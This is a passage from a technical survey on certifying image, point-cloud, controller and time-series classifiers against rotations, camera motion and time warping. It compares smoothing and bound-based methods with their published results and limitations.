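The limit E comes from sample pictures, so the guarantee applies only to the distribution they represent. Fischer and colleagues showed, with 99.9% confidence, that E is valid for at least 99% of pictures from that distribution. Nobody can tell whether a particular new picture belongs to the remaining 1%, and the 99% figure no longer holds if the camera starts producing a different kind of picture.

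| Dataset | Single network, clean | Vote, accuracy | Median certified angle | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 44.9° | 2.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 56% | 25.4° | 96 s |
| ImageNet, ten broad classes | 84% | 73% | 30° | 86 s |
| ImageNet, all classes | 32% | 23% | 16.2° | 86 s |

The accuracy column counts pictures that the vote labels correctly and certifies up to some angle, even one below 30 degrees. Li and colleagues report that DistSPT certified the whole range from −30 to 30 degrees for only 22% of CIFAR-10 images. Nested voting also takes a lot of computation. For the CIFAR-10 row, each picture required two million network runs, with 10,000 noisy copies at each of 200 random angles.

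The guarantee is weaker for the ImageNet rows. Bounding the interpolation error over every angle was too slow for large images, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among ten random angles. This guarantee holds against an attacker who picks angles at random, but not against one who searches for the worst angle.

### Recovering the possible originals

The third method, IndivSPT, gives a guarantee for each input it receives. It can't measure the interpolation error without the original image, so it bounds that error over every original that could have produced the received image x′.

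One pixel in a row is enough to show how. Suppose the received pixel has brightness 0.9 and came from two neighbouring original pixels, a and b, by a shift of between 0.2 and 0.4 of a pixel. Then

0.9 = (1 − s) · a + s · b, with s between 0.2 and 0.4.

Solving for a gives (0.9 − s · b)/(1 − s). The only constraint on b is that it lies between 0 and 1. The smallest possible value of a is 0.83, at s = 0.4 and b = 1. No pixel can be brighter than 1, so the original pixel was between 0.83 and 1. A received brightness of 0.5 is much less informative, because the original pixel could then be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.83.

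Several received pixels usually depend on the same original pixel, and each gives an interval for its value. The program keeps only the values that lie in all of these intervals. It can then repeat the calculation with the new intervals instead of the range from 0 to 1. If a first pass shows that b was at least 0.6, the mid-grey pixel's interval for a shrinks from 0.17–0.83 to 0.17–0.48. Fischer and colleagues do this in two dimensions and repeat it ten times to get upper and lower bounds for the whole original picture. They also split the range of angles into pieces. If some pixel has no possible value for a piece, no original could have produced x′ at those angles, so the program discards them.

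The IndivSPT experiments used only MNIST. For attacked digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, the vote was correct 98% of the time, and for 76% of these correct answers the program certified that the original digit would get the same label. Analyzing the possible originals took about one second per image, and voting took another 45. For shifts of up to one pixel, the vote was correct on 71% of attacked digits, and the program certified 88% of those. This took nearly 160 seconds per image because the program could rule out fewer shifts than angles and had more candidates to process. The program bounds the original image with simple intervals, which are loose, and larger images make the problem harder.

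### Covering the rotation with small balls

TSS avoids double interpolation by not rotating the input during the vote at all. For rotation and scaling, its smoothed classifier adds only pixel noise. The rotations appear in the certificate instead, which starts from a known picture:

1. The program turns the picture to N evenly spaced angles across the range.
2. At each angle it holds a vote over noisy copies, which gives an l2 radius within which the label can't change.
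3. It bounds the largest distance M from any turned picture in the range to the nearest of the N samples.
4. If every radius is larger than M, the balls around the samples cover the whole curve of turned pictures, and the label is safe at every angle.

Li and colleagues bound M by placing a second, finer set of angles between each neighbouring pair. They compute the distances at these finer angles and, as DeepG does, use a Lipschitz constant to allow for the angles in between. Their CIFAR-10 example has 556 main angles and 200 finer ones in each gap. The program makes about 111,000 rotated pictures, which takes less than two seconds, but holds votes only at the 556 main angles. M doesn't depend on the network, so it can be reused for a later model.

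The main angles have to be close together because the balls around them are small. For CIFAR-10 rotations, Li and colleagues used pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and at most 10,000 samples per vote. They divided the total error probability of 0.001 among all the angles. With 556 angles, even a unanimous vote then gives a radius of only about 0.15, so every turned picture must lie within that l2 distance of the picture at one of the main angles. An ImageNet picture has far more pixels, and the same small turn moves it further, so they raised the standard deviation to 0.5.

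To save time, the program checks the radius after each batch of samples and moves to the next angle once the radius exceeds M. If any vote fails, it stops trying to certify the picture. The published procedure does not correct for checking the same confidence bound repeatedly, so the true error probability could be somewhat above the stated 0.1%.

The method extends to rotation combined with brightness changes by adding random brightness to the pixel noise. The required radius then grows from M to √(M² + (σ/σ_b)² · b₀²), where σ_b is the brightness noise and b₀ the largest brightness change. On ImageNet, adding brightness changes of up to 20% to rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered certified accuracy from 30.4% to 26.8%.

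### How much TSS certified

Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset. The attack columns below give the lowest accuracy under three attacks, two of them designed for these transformations. The ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on ImageNet.

| Dataset and range | TSS, clean | TSS, certified | TSS, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked | Time per image |
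|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 83.2% | 70.6% | 76.4% | 65.4% | 53 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 30° | 82.6% | 63.6% | 69.2% | 21.4% | 141 s |
| ImageNet, brightness 40% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% | 45 s |
| ImageNet, contrast and brightness 40% | 72.2% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% | 326 s |
| ImageNet, blur up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% | 46 s |
| ImageNet, rotation 30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% | 39 min |
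| ImageNet, scaling 30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% | 20 min |

The brightness result is close to ideal. Voting lowers clean accuracy by about two points, and the certified share is within half a point of the accuracy under attack, so hardly any robust images go uncertified.

For rotation on ImageNet, the 30.4% was the first certificate of its kind at that scale to hold against any choice of angle, but clean accuracy fell by 28 points. Under attack, the smoothed classifier was less than one point more accurate than the ordinary network for rotation, and 13 points less accurate for scaling. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling is too weak an attack to do much harm even to an undefended ImageNet model. The certificate still provides a guarantee that testing can't. The smoothed classifier's true worst-case accuracy under rotation lies between 30.4% and 37.8%, whereas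 the ordinary network's might be below 37.0% because the attacks could have missed worse angles.

Pixel noise is the main reason for the loss. When Li and colleagues halved it from 0.5 to 0.25, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose to 55.6%, but certified accuracy for rotation fell to 9.8% because the balls became too small to cover the gaps. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy to 32.2% and certified accuracy to 20.0%.

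Deterministic methods have caught up on small images. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, FGV and Super-DeepG certify 63% to 65% in a second or two, slightly below TSS's 70.6%, but their certificates cover a single run of the network. The networks differ, and TSS blacks out everything outside a central disc, so the gap of a few points is weak evidence about which method is better.

### Changes without a formula

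Some changes, such as zoom blur or pixelation, don't compose and may have no convenient formula. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate the change. This *surrogate* has the form

τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)),

where F₁ encodes the strength of the change θ, F₂ encodes the picture, and H turns the sum of the two codes back into a picture. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to θ and further noise to the sum inside the surrogate.

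The inner noise masks the part of the change that fails to compose, at the price of a smaller radius. In the basic form of the theorem, the usual radius is divided by

M* = max √(1 + ‖∂F₂(y_ξ)/∂ξ − ∂F₁(θ)/∂θ‖²),

where y_ξ is the picture after a change of strength ξ. If the surrogate composes perfectly, encoding the changed picture moves the code exactly as F₁ does. The two derivatives then cancel, M* is 1, and the radius is the same as for brightness. If the derivatives differ by √3, M* is 2 and the radius is halved.

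This approach handles changes that the other methods can't express, but it adds two ways for a certificate to be wrong. First, the proof is about the surrogate's pictures, so it covers real zoom blur only if the surrogate is accurate enough for every picture and strength in the range. Hao and colleagues bound the effect of this error and consider it negligible in practice. Second, M* is a maximum over all strengths, so a numerical search that missed the true maximum would overstate the radius.

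### Computing the guarantee numerically

TSS needs a new derivation for each combination of transformations. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) replaces the derivation with a computation. It treats the smoothed probability h of the correct class as a function of the transformation parameter β and bounds its rate of change by a product p(h) · g(β). Dividing by p(h) and integrating along a path from the original image to the transformed one gives a limit on how far h can fall. If h can't fall to one half, the transformation can't change the label. For normal noise on an additive parameter, this reproduces the familiar radius. For harder combinations, the method estimates p and g from random samples, once for each pair of network and transformation.

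They compared the methods on 500 ImageNet pictures with 1,000 samples each:

| Range | General Lipschitz | TSS | GSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Gaussian blur, 1 to 4 | 59% | 59% | 0% |
| Contrast 0.6 to 1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62% | 59% | 62% |
| Shift ±56 pixels in both directions | 49% | 28% | 45% |
| Brightness ±0.2, shift ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% | – |
| Contrast 0.8 to 1.2, shift ±25 pixels | 9% | – | – |

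The two large gaps between General Lipschitz and TSS need caution. With normal noise, shifts and brightness changes are additive, so both methods should give the same radius for the same votes, and no sound method can exceed it. In the fifth row, a picture shifted by 56 pixels in both directions and brightened by 0.2 is about 2.7 standard deviations of noise from the original, but 1,000 unanimous votes can certify at most about 2.4. The 46% is therefore possible only if the tested range leaves out such combined extremes. Differences in training, differences in how the range was measured, or numerical error could explain the gaps, and the published comparison doesn't separate these causes.

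Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that their numerical scheme introduces errors, which they expect to shrink with more samples. They attribute the 9% in the last row to too much smoothing. Wide contrast changes combined with shifts often leave the correct class with less than half of the vote, in which case their condition can't hold. Their method covers only resolvable transformations, so it can't certify robustness to interpolated rotation.

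### Large pretrained models

These experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and their ordinary ImageNet networks reached only 74% to 76% clean accuracy. Smoothing uses only a model's outputs, so newer and larger models can replace them. How well this works depends on the kind of noise. In Fischer and colleagues' heuristic test on ImageNet, voting over rotations kept the network's full 76% accuracy without special training, because the network already handled most rotated photographs. Pixel noise is much less like an ordinary network's training data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that a smoothed classifier tends to perform poorly if its base model was not trained on noisy images.

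Denoised smoothing is meant to avoid that training. It uses a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before an existing classifier labels it. The cleaned pictures still differ slightly from real ones, which is the *covariate shift* of the title. This work concerns pixel noise, but TSS could use a better pixel-noise classifier directly, since its rotation certificates require only the l2 radii. TSS could also use tighter calculations of the radius from a given vote, such as those in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

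Smoothing is harder to apply to models that combine pictures and text. It was designed for classifiers with a fixed list of labels, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out, whereas these models can answer in free text, where two different answers may mean the same thing. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead uses text prompts to represent the transformations. Prompts can describe weather or facial features, which no angle or scale factor can express. But a prompt defines a family of transformations less precisely than a formula does, so it is harder to say which real pictures the certificate covers.

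Generated pictures can also replace random noise in the vote. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) votes over synthetic views of objects in radar images. In tests with the same number of samples, this gave higher accuracy under attack than pixel noise and also improved accuracy on untouched images, although each sample took more computation. These test results do not prove robustness.

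### The cost of a vote

Smoothing certifies a smoothed classifier built from the trained network, not the trained network itself. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, makes this point in general terms. If a system runs the trained network only once per picture to save time, the certificate does not apply to its answers.

Voting is slow because each prediction takes many network runs. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of the approach. Classifying 30 pictures a second from a camera, with 1,000 votes per picture, would take 30,000 network runs a second. The runs are independent, so more processors help, but a large model makes each run take more computation. Certificates often take tens or hundreds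 of thousands of runs per picture, though developers can compute them in advance for a test set.

The theorem also assumes the exact probabilities behind the vote, but a running system uses a finite number of samples, so its result can differ. In the brightness example, the radius was just over 0.49. At a change of 0.4, the correct class is still guaranteed at least 68% of the probability, and a vote of 1,000 samples will almost certainly find it. At 0.49, the guaranteed share is only about 50.5%. In the worst case, more than a third of fresh 1,000-sample votes would then fail to give the correct class a majority. A system can abstain when the vote is close, but it then needs another way to handle those pictures.

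The stated error probability is a smaller problem. At 0.001 per picture, a test on 500 pictures produces at most 0.5 false certificates on average, which changes the certified share by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The probability doesn't account for software bugs, which could cause larger errors. Li and colleagues thank an outside researcher for finding a bug in their first implementation.

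## Camera motion and three-dimensional scenes

A program can rotate or scale a picture without knowing anything about the scene, but to compute the view from a camera that has moved, it needs to know how far away things are, and the picture alone doesn't show that. In the standard *pinhole* model, a point at sideways distance X and depth Z appears f·X/Z pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the camera moves sideways by t, the point moves by f·t/Z pixels in the image. With f = 500 and a camera movement of 10 cm, a cup 1 metre away moves 50 pixels and a wall 10 metres away moves 5.

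The movement also uncovers a strip of wall, up to 45 pixels wide, that the cup was hiding. Nothing in the original picture determines what is there. At the edge of the cup, pixels jump from one colour to another, which makes their values hard to enclose between lines. If the camera only turns on the spot, depth has no effect and no hidden wall appears, but the turn still stretches the picture unevenly and brings new scenery into view at one side.

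Each method therefore needs some information about the scene, and its certificates hold only if that information is right:

| Approach | What it must know |
|---|---|
| Formula for a flat surface | Focal length and, unless the camera only turns, the position of the surface |
| Vote over camera positions | A dense, coloured 3D map of the whole scene |
| Vote over pixel noise at sampled camera positions | The same map, or one depth image and an assumption about hidden parts |
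| Bounds for a point-cloud classifier | The measured points |
| Learned image generator | That the generator imitates real pictures closely enough |
| Bounds for a controller | A separate image layer for each object, and the system's equations of motion |

### The map between two views of a plane

Depth causes no difficulty if everything relevant lies on one plane, such as a traffic sign or a runway. Write X for a point on the plane in the first camera's coordinates. The plane consists of the points with nᵀX + d = 0, where n is the direction perpendicular to it and the size of d is its distance from the camera. After the camera moves, the same point has the coordinates RX + t, where R describes the turn and t the shift. On the plane, −nᵀX/d equals 1, so multiplying t by it changes nothing:

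RX + t = RX − t(nᵀX)/d = (R − t·nᵀ/d)X.

The same matrix now works for every point on the plane, whatever its depth. A camera matrix K, which contains the focal length and the image centre, converts coordinates to pixels. A pixel p₀ in the first picture therefore moves to

p = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹p₀,

where pixels have a third coordinate, and dividing by it at the end produces the perspective. This map is called a *homography*. Durand and colleagues use it to extend the piecewise-linear pixel bounds from image rotations to camera movements. They assume that they know the lens distortion and that nothing blocks the view of the plane.

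For yaw, t is zero and the plane disappears from the formula, so the result also holds for scenes that aren't flat. If a new pixel lies a to the right of the image centre and b above or below it, its source point after a yaw of ψ is

a₀ = f · (f sin ψ + a cos ψ)/(f cos ψ − a sin ψ), b₀ = f · b/(f cos ψ − a sin ψ).

With a focal length of 50 pixels and a yaw of 5 degrees, the central pixel is 4.4 pixels from its source point, while a pixel 15 to the right of center is 4.9 pixels from its own. In a picture 32 pixels wide, the second source point is outside the frame, so that pixel's value comes from the padding.

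The denominator is zero when tan ψ = f/a. At this critical angle, the line of sight through the new pixel runs parallel to the original image plane and never meets it, so the source point moves off to infinity. The rate of change of a₀ is

f(f² + a²)/(f cos ψ − a sin ψ)²,

which has no upper limit on a range that contains the critical angle. Without a finite Lipschitz constant, the program can't correct its lines. For the pixel at a = 15, the critical angle is 73.3 degrees. The source point moves about 1 pixel per degree at a yaw of 5 degrees, 16 at 60 degrees and more than 30,000 at 73 degrees. Durand and colleagues found critical angles between 72 and 90 degrees for their pictures, well outside the ranges they tested, which ended at 20 degrees.

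A finite constant can still be too small to give a sound bound. In April 2026 they corrected their code because the constant had left out the slope of the bounding line. The gap between that line and the pixel curve can change as fast as the sum of their absolute slopes.

### Certified shares for camera movements

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images per dataset, including German traffic signs. For a level camera above a ground plane, some movements reduce to simple changes of the image:

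| Movement | Effect on the image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | Rotation | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | Perspective | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | Perspective | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | Perspective | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | Shearing | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | Vertical stretch | 53% | 24% | 0% |

They attribute the higher shares for roll and sideways movement to the absence of perspective effects and to training on similar changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because their formula for vertical movement has no perspective effect either, and CIFAR-10 reached only 24% there. The assumed height of the camera also matters, since a one-metre movement changes the picture less from higher up. A real truck isn't flat, so for CIFAR-10 the last three rows describe a camera moving over a flat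 print of a truck, not past the truck itself.

The zeros for traffic signs don't prove that the network fails on every sign. In the six tests, 178 runs timed out, and others ended with counterexamples that may exist only in VENUS's relaxation. Durand and colleagues ran no attacks to check which uncertified images have real errors. The network is probably fragile, because earlier work found it vulnerable even to small pixel changes, and replacing the black border with mirrored content did not alter the result. For a wider CIFAR-10 network, half of the 100 yaw runs timed out, so we can infer little about the other images from its certified share of 6%.

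On MNIST, the certified share fell quickly as the yaw range grew:

| Yaw, from 0 to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

Part of this fall comes from the method, which handled each range as a single piece, and longer pixel curves are harder to enclose. Durand and colleagues mention input splitting as the usual remedy, and Super-DeepG's results for rotation show how much it can help. But some of the failures at 10 degrees probably reflect real misclassifications. With a focal length of 50 pixels, a 10-degree turn moves the image by nearly 9 pixels, almost a third of its width.

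They also tried the method on a network that detects whether a runway is visible, as an aid to pilots. They chose this use because a mistake would not be critical. They reduced the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and left out difficult cases. A runway counted as visible if it covered more than 25 pixels and as not visible if it covered less than one. The network classified 594 of 656 test pictures correctly. The verifier certified 16% of a sample of these correctly classified pictures for translations of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

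These movements are tiny at that resolution. If the camera's field of view is 60 degrees, a yaw of 1 degree moves the picture by half a pixel, and a sideways shift of 10 cm moves a runway 500 metres away by less than a hundredth of a pixel. It would be surprising if such small changes altered the network's label for 84% of the pictures, so the bounds may be responsible for the low shares. In the benchmark tests, the program widened every bound by a tolerance of 0.01, however small the movement. With the same tolerance here, the relaxation would contain every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.01. The runway network wasn't trained to resist such changes, so it may mislabel some of those pictures. The low shares therefore don't show how often a real camera movement would cause the classifier to make an error.

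### Votes over camera positions

Most scenes have depth. In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) start from a *point cloud*, a dense set of coloured points in space that covers the whole room. A program renders the view from any camera position by projecting all the points onto the image and keeping the nearest one at each pixel, which accounts for depth and occlusion. The smoothed classifier returns the most common prediction across images rendered from random camera positions around the current one.

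This removes the difficulty with interpolated rotation, because the program makes every picture directly from the point cloud rather than from an earlier picture. Two movements along the same axis, or two turns about it, add up exactly, so the smoothing theorem applies with the camera movement as its parameter. Each movement can also be reversed exactly, so a vote at the camera's present position covers every earlier position within the certified radius, even if the original position is unknown.

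Hu and colleagues tested the method on MetaRoom, a simulated 3-by-3-metre room in which a small table holds one of 20 objects for the network to name. The figures below are for a ResNet-50 network trained on randomly moved views, with 120 test pictures, 1,000 random camera positions per vote and 99% confidence. The attack tried 100 positions in each range.

| Movement, either way | Single network, attacked | Vote, clean | Vote, attacked | Vote, certified |
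|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards or away, 10 cm | 77.5% | 86.7% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Sideways, 5 cm | 63.3% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Up or down, 5 cm | 84.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| Roll, 7° | 86.7% | 95.0% | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Pitch, 2.5° | 85.0% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Yaw, 2.5° | 93.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

Except for sideways movement, the certified share is within about five points of the accuracy under attack, so few robust pictures go uncertified.

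However, the vote needs pictures from many camera positions. A program with a map of the room can compute them, but a robot without a map has to move its camera for every prediction. Hu and colleagues tested this on six objects with a robot arm, using ten camera positions per vote. Under small camera movements, the vote was 0.1 to 3.5 points more accurate than the single network. The researchers did not certify any of the arm's predictions.

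In *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the same group adds the noise to the pixels rather than to the camera motion. As in the TSS method for rotation, the program holds votes at evenly spaced camera positions and checks that the certified balls cover everything in between. The point cloud simplifies this check. As the camera moves along one axis, a pixel shows one point of the scene until another point replaces it. If each step is shorter than the shortest movement over which any point stays in a pixel, each pixel of an in-between picture matches the same pixel in one of the two neighbouring sampled pictures.

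Let D be the l2 distance between the two neighbours. At every pixel, the in-between picture matches at least one of them, so its squared distances to the two add up to at most D². It is therefore within D/√2 of one of them. If every vote has a certified radius larger than the largest D/√2 over all neighbouring pairs, the label is guaranteed not to change at any camera position in the range.

For movements of up to 10 mm towards or away from the object, the method needed 3,500 projected pictures instead of 10,000. With a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification, it certified 39.2% of test pictures, compared with 49.1% for a vote over camera positions on comparable networks. The abstract's figure of about 80% certified accuracy is the ratio of these two percentages. Without the diffusion model, the method certified 22.3%, and for a yaw of a quarter of a degree it certified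 about 15%.

One version needs only a single depth image, such as one from a stereo camera. It assumes that any hidden point that comes into view is no closer to the camera than a known point that appears at almost the same place in the image. A thin pole hidden behind a box could violate this assumption once the camera moves past the edge of the box. All versions also assume that each pixel shows exactly one point, whereas a real sensor blends light from a small area. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the certificates with real cameras.

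Deterministic methods can also start from a 3D model. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues for these methods by raising the same objection to probabilistic certificates as Yang and colleagues. So far, the methods have covered only very small ranges of camera motion. In the MetaRoom benchmark, described by Kaulen and colleagues, a typical translation is 0.01 mm, one ten-thousandth of the 10 cm range for the vote over camera positions.

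*Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds the pictures for much larger movements, such as a 10 cm shift. Its scenes consist of *Gaussian splats*, soft coloured blobs that a program fits to photographs. When either of two blobs could be in front, depending on the camera position, the bounds have to allow for both orders, and many such cases together make the bounds loose. The bounds enclose every picture that the splat model can produce, but they may miss what a real camera would record if the blobs match the room poorly.

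### Classifiers that read point clouds

Some networks take a point cloud as input, for example from a laser scanner, instead of a picture. Certifying them is easier in one respect, because a rotation moves each point along a smooth curve and requires no interpolation. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) presents 3DCertify, which uses this smoothness. It approximates each coordinate by its tangent line at the middle of the range of angles and bounds the error with second derivatives.

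Rotating the point (1, 1, 1) about the vertical axis gives it the first coordinate cos θ − sin θ, whose tangent at θ = 0 is 1 − θ. For angles up to 90 degrees either way, interval arithmetic bounds the tangent's error between −2.47 and 1.23, while the true error lies between −1.57 and 0. For angles up to 10 degrees, the computed bounds are −0.018 and 0, so the tangent is almost exact. The program needs no sampling or search, and on transformations with several parameters it was up to a thousand times faster than a version of DeepG adapted to three dimensions.

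PointNet, the network that Lorenz and colleagues certified, computes features for each point and then takes the maximum of each feature over all the points, so that their order doesn't matter. The maximum is the difficult step to bound tightly. Suppose two points have the feature values 1 + θ and 1 − θ, with θ between −0.5 and 0.5. Their maximum is never below 1, but the usual lower bound uses only one of the two values and is therefore 0.5. With thousands of points, such gaps add up. A tighter bound for this step increased certification by up to 15.6%. Lorenz and colleagues certified 95.7% of point clouds for rotations of up to 60 degrees either way.

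*Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Point Cloud Models* (2022) applies voting to the same problem with a method called TPC. The method treats rotations, which compose exactly, separately from changes such as tapering, which compose only indirectly. TPC certified 69.2% of point clouds for rotations of up to 10 degrees about any axis. For twists of up to 20 degrees about the vertical axis, it raised the certified share from 20.3% to 83.8%. Unlike 3DCertify's certificates, TPC's are probabilistic and apply only to the prediction chosen by vote.

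Both methods rotate points that a sensor has already measured. If the sensor moves around a car, it measures different points on the bodywork, including some on a side that was hidden before. A certificate for rotated points doesn't cover these new measurements.

### Pictures from a learned generator

When no formula or 3D map is available, a network can learn the change from examples. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM-Based Specifications* (Harleen Hanspal and Alessio Lomuscio, 2023) does this with a latent variable model (LVM), which describes each picture by a short list of numbers called its *latent code*. Changing the code can turn an object or change the viewpoint. According to Durand and colleagues, the method attaches an encoding part to the network and verifies the property over a region of codes. This is very efficient, but it modifies the network under test.

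A certificate of this kind covers the images generated from the codes in the region. Applying it to a real camera requires assuming that the region contains a code for every real view in the range, and that each of these codes reproduces its view accurately. If the generator has not learned how a shadow moves when the viewpoint changes, the certificate leaves out the true shadow, however accurate the verifier is. Comparing generated views with real photographs can reveal such errors, but only for the views compared. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that methods based on learned generators may therefore fail to enclose all the true observations. A verifier could widen its bounds by the generator's largest error if that were known, but a finite set of photographs doesn't establish it.

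### A controller that acts on what it sees

A robot's camera view determines its next action, which determines the next view. A certificate for one picture can't cover this loop because later pictures aren't known in advance. Estornell and colleagues therefore start with a range of possible states, such as the angles and speeds of a mechanical arm, and bound everything that could follow from them.

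They avoid generators by dividing the view into layers, one for each moving object. Acrobot, one of their test systems, consists of two linked arms. The first arm's layer rotates by the first joint angle. The second arm's layer rotates by its own angle and also moves with the end of the first arm. Each layer has a mask α, which is 1 where the object covers a pixel and 0 where it doesn't. With one object of brightness Y in front of a background Y₀, the pixel has the value

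αY + (1 − α)Y₀.

With more objects, the program repeats this from back to front. One time step then works as follows:

1. Calculate the range of each layer's rotation and shift from the range of states.
2. Use DeepG to find linear bounds on the pixels and mask of each layer.
3. Use CROWN to combine the layers into bounds on the whole picture.
4. Carry these bounds through the controller to get a range of possible actions.
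5. Put the states and actions into the equations of motion to get a box that contains every possible next state.

This box is the starting range for the next step. If every step is sound, the boxes together contain all trajectories from the original range of states. If none of the first ten boxes overlaps with the states in which the arm hits something, an arm that starts in that range cannot hit anything within ten steps, but it could still do so later.

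The boxes tend to grow even if the real system settles down. Suppose x is the distance from a target and the controller always applies the action −x/2, which halves the distance. If x starts between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. But if the program treats the state and the action as independent intervals, it adds [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] to get [−1.5, 1.5]. After five steps, its range extends to 7.6 in each direction, while the true range extends to 0.03. The published algorithm also passes states and actions to the equations of motion as separate ranges. Estornell and colleagues expect that analysing several steps at once or splitting the ranges would give tighter results.

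The experiments used three simple simulated systems: Acrobot, a pendulum, and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. The controllers were six-layer networks that took colour pictures of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The bounds remained useful for several time steps but loosened with each one, most of all for Acrobot's second arm. At the highest resolution, bounding the picture for one step took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot. Larger pictures tended to give looser bounds, but each resolution had its own controller, so differences in the controllers' behaviour could also have contributed.

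The claim about a trajectory depends on the equations of motion and on the layered drawing of the scene. Both are exact in a simulator that draws scenes in layers, but a real camera also records shadows, reflections and people walking past. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that a physical robot would need further guarantees connecting the simulation to reality.

Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) gives probabilistic guarantees on the actions a robot can take when what its camera sees changes. It builds on training that directly shrinks the range of outputs the verifier computes, much as certified training does for classifiers. It also cites a 2026 method by Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff that bounds the camera's position from the image. Such a bound could supply the range of starting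 states that a trajectory proof needs.

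## Time warps and other changes to sequences

A time series is a sequence of numbers recorded at regular intervals, such as a heart trace or the readings of a temperature sensor. The event it records can happen early or late, run fast or slow, or vary in speed, often without changing the correct label. Shifting or stretching a whole series is the one-dimensional version of translating or scaling an image. Local warping, which stretches some parts of the series and compresses others, has far more parameters and needs other methods.

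### Uniform changes and free warping

A uniform shift or stretch of a time series has one parameter and uses the same formula and interpolation as for a single row of pixels. The earlier example of a pixel with brightness 0.2 and neighbours of 0.8 and 0.4 could equally describe three successive sensor readings. DeepG's bounding lines, input splitting and votes over random shifts therefore also apply to time series, although the experiments with these methods used images.

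In a local warp, each reading can have its own delay, as long as the order stays the same. A series of 50 readings then has up to 50 parameters, and splitting each parameter's range in two would give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Researchers instead choose a distance that is small between warped copies of the same series and certify every series within some radius of the input.

The l2 distance is a poor choice for time series for the same reason as for images, because a short delay can change almost every reading, but much of the work on time series still uses it. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the votes of a smoothed classifier more consistent by averaging its predictions over several masked copies of the series, but the certificate covers only an l2 ball.

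### Dynamic time warping

*Dynamic time warping* (DTW) measures how different two series remain after their time axes have stretched to match as well as possible. An *alignment* of series x and y, each with T readings, is a list of pairs (i, j) that match reading i of x with reading j of y. The list starts at (1, 1) and ends at (T, T), and each new pair moves one place forward in x, in y or in both. The DTW distance is the smallest total difference that any alignment gives:

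DTW(x, y) = min √( Σ (x_i − y_j)² ), with the sum over all pairs in the alignment.

Take x = 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and y = 0, 0, 0, 1.2, 0, which has the same peak one step later and slightly higher. Their l2 distance is √(1² + 1.2²), or 1.56. The best alignment matches the second reading of x twice:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of x | 1st: 0 | 2nd: 0 | 2nd: 0 | 3rd: 1 | 4th: 0 | 5th: 0 |
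| Reading of y | 1st: 0 | 2nd: 0 | 3rd: 0 | 4th: 1.2 | 5th: 0 | 5th: 0 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The DTW distance is √0.04 = 0.2, which is the difference in height alone. Two series of 50 readings have more than 10³⁶ alignments, but a program can find the best one by filling in a table of 50 by 50 cells, one for each pair of readings. Each cell holds the smallest total of squared differences for any alignment up to that pair. This total is the pair's own squared difference plus the smallest total among the three pairs that could come just before it.

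DTW can be zero for series that look quite different. The series 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 is at distance zero from x, because all three of its 1s can match the single peak in x. Users of DTW have to decide whether such a pair should get the same label. In a heart trace, for example, an unusually wide beat can be the symptom a doctor is looking for. Programs often limit the stretching with a window w, which allows two points to match only if their positions differ by at most w.

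### From a noisy vote to a DTW radius

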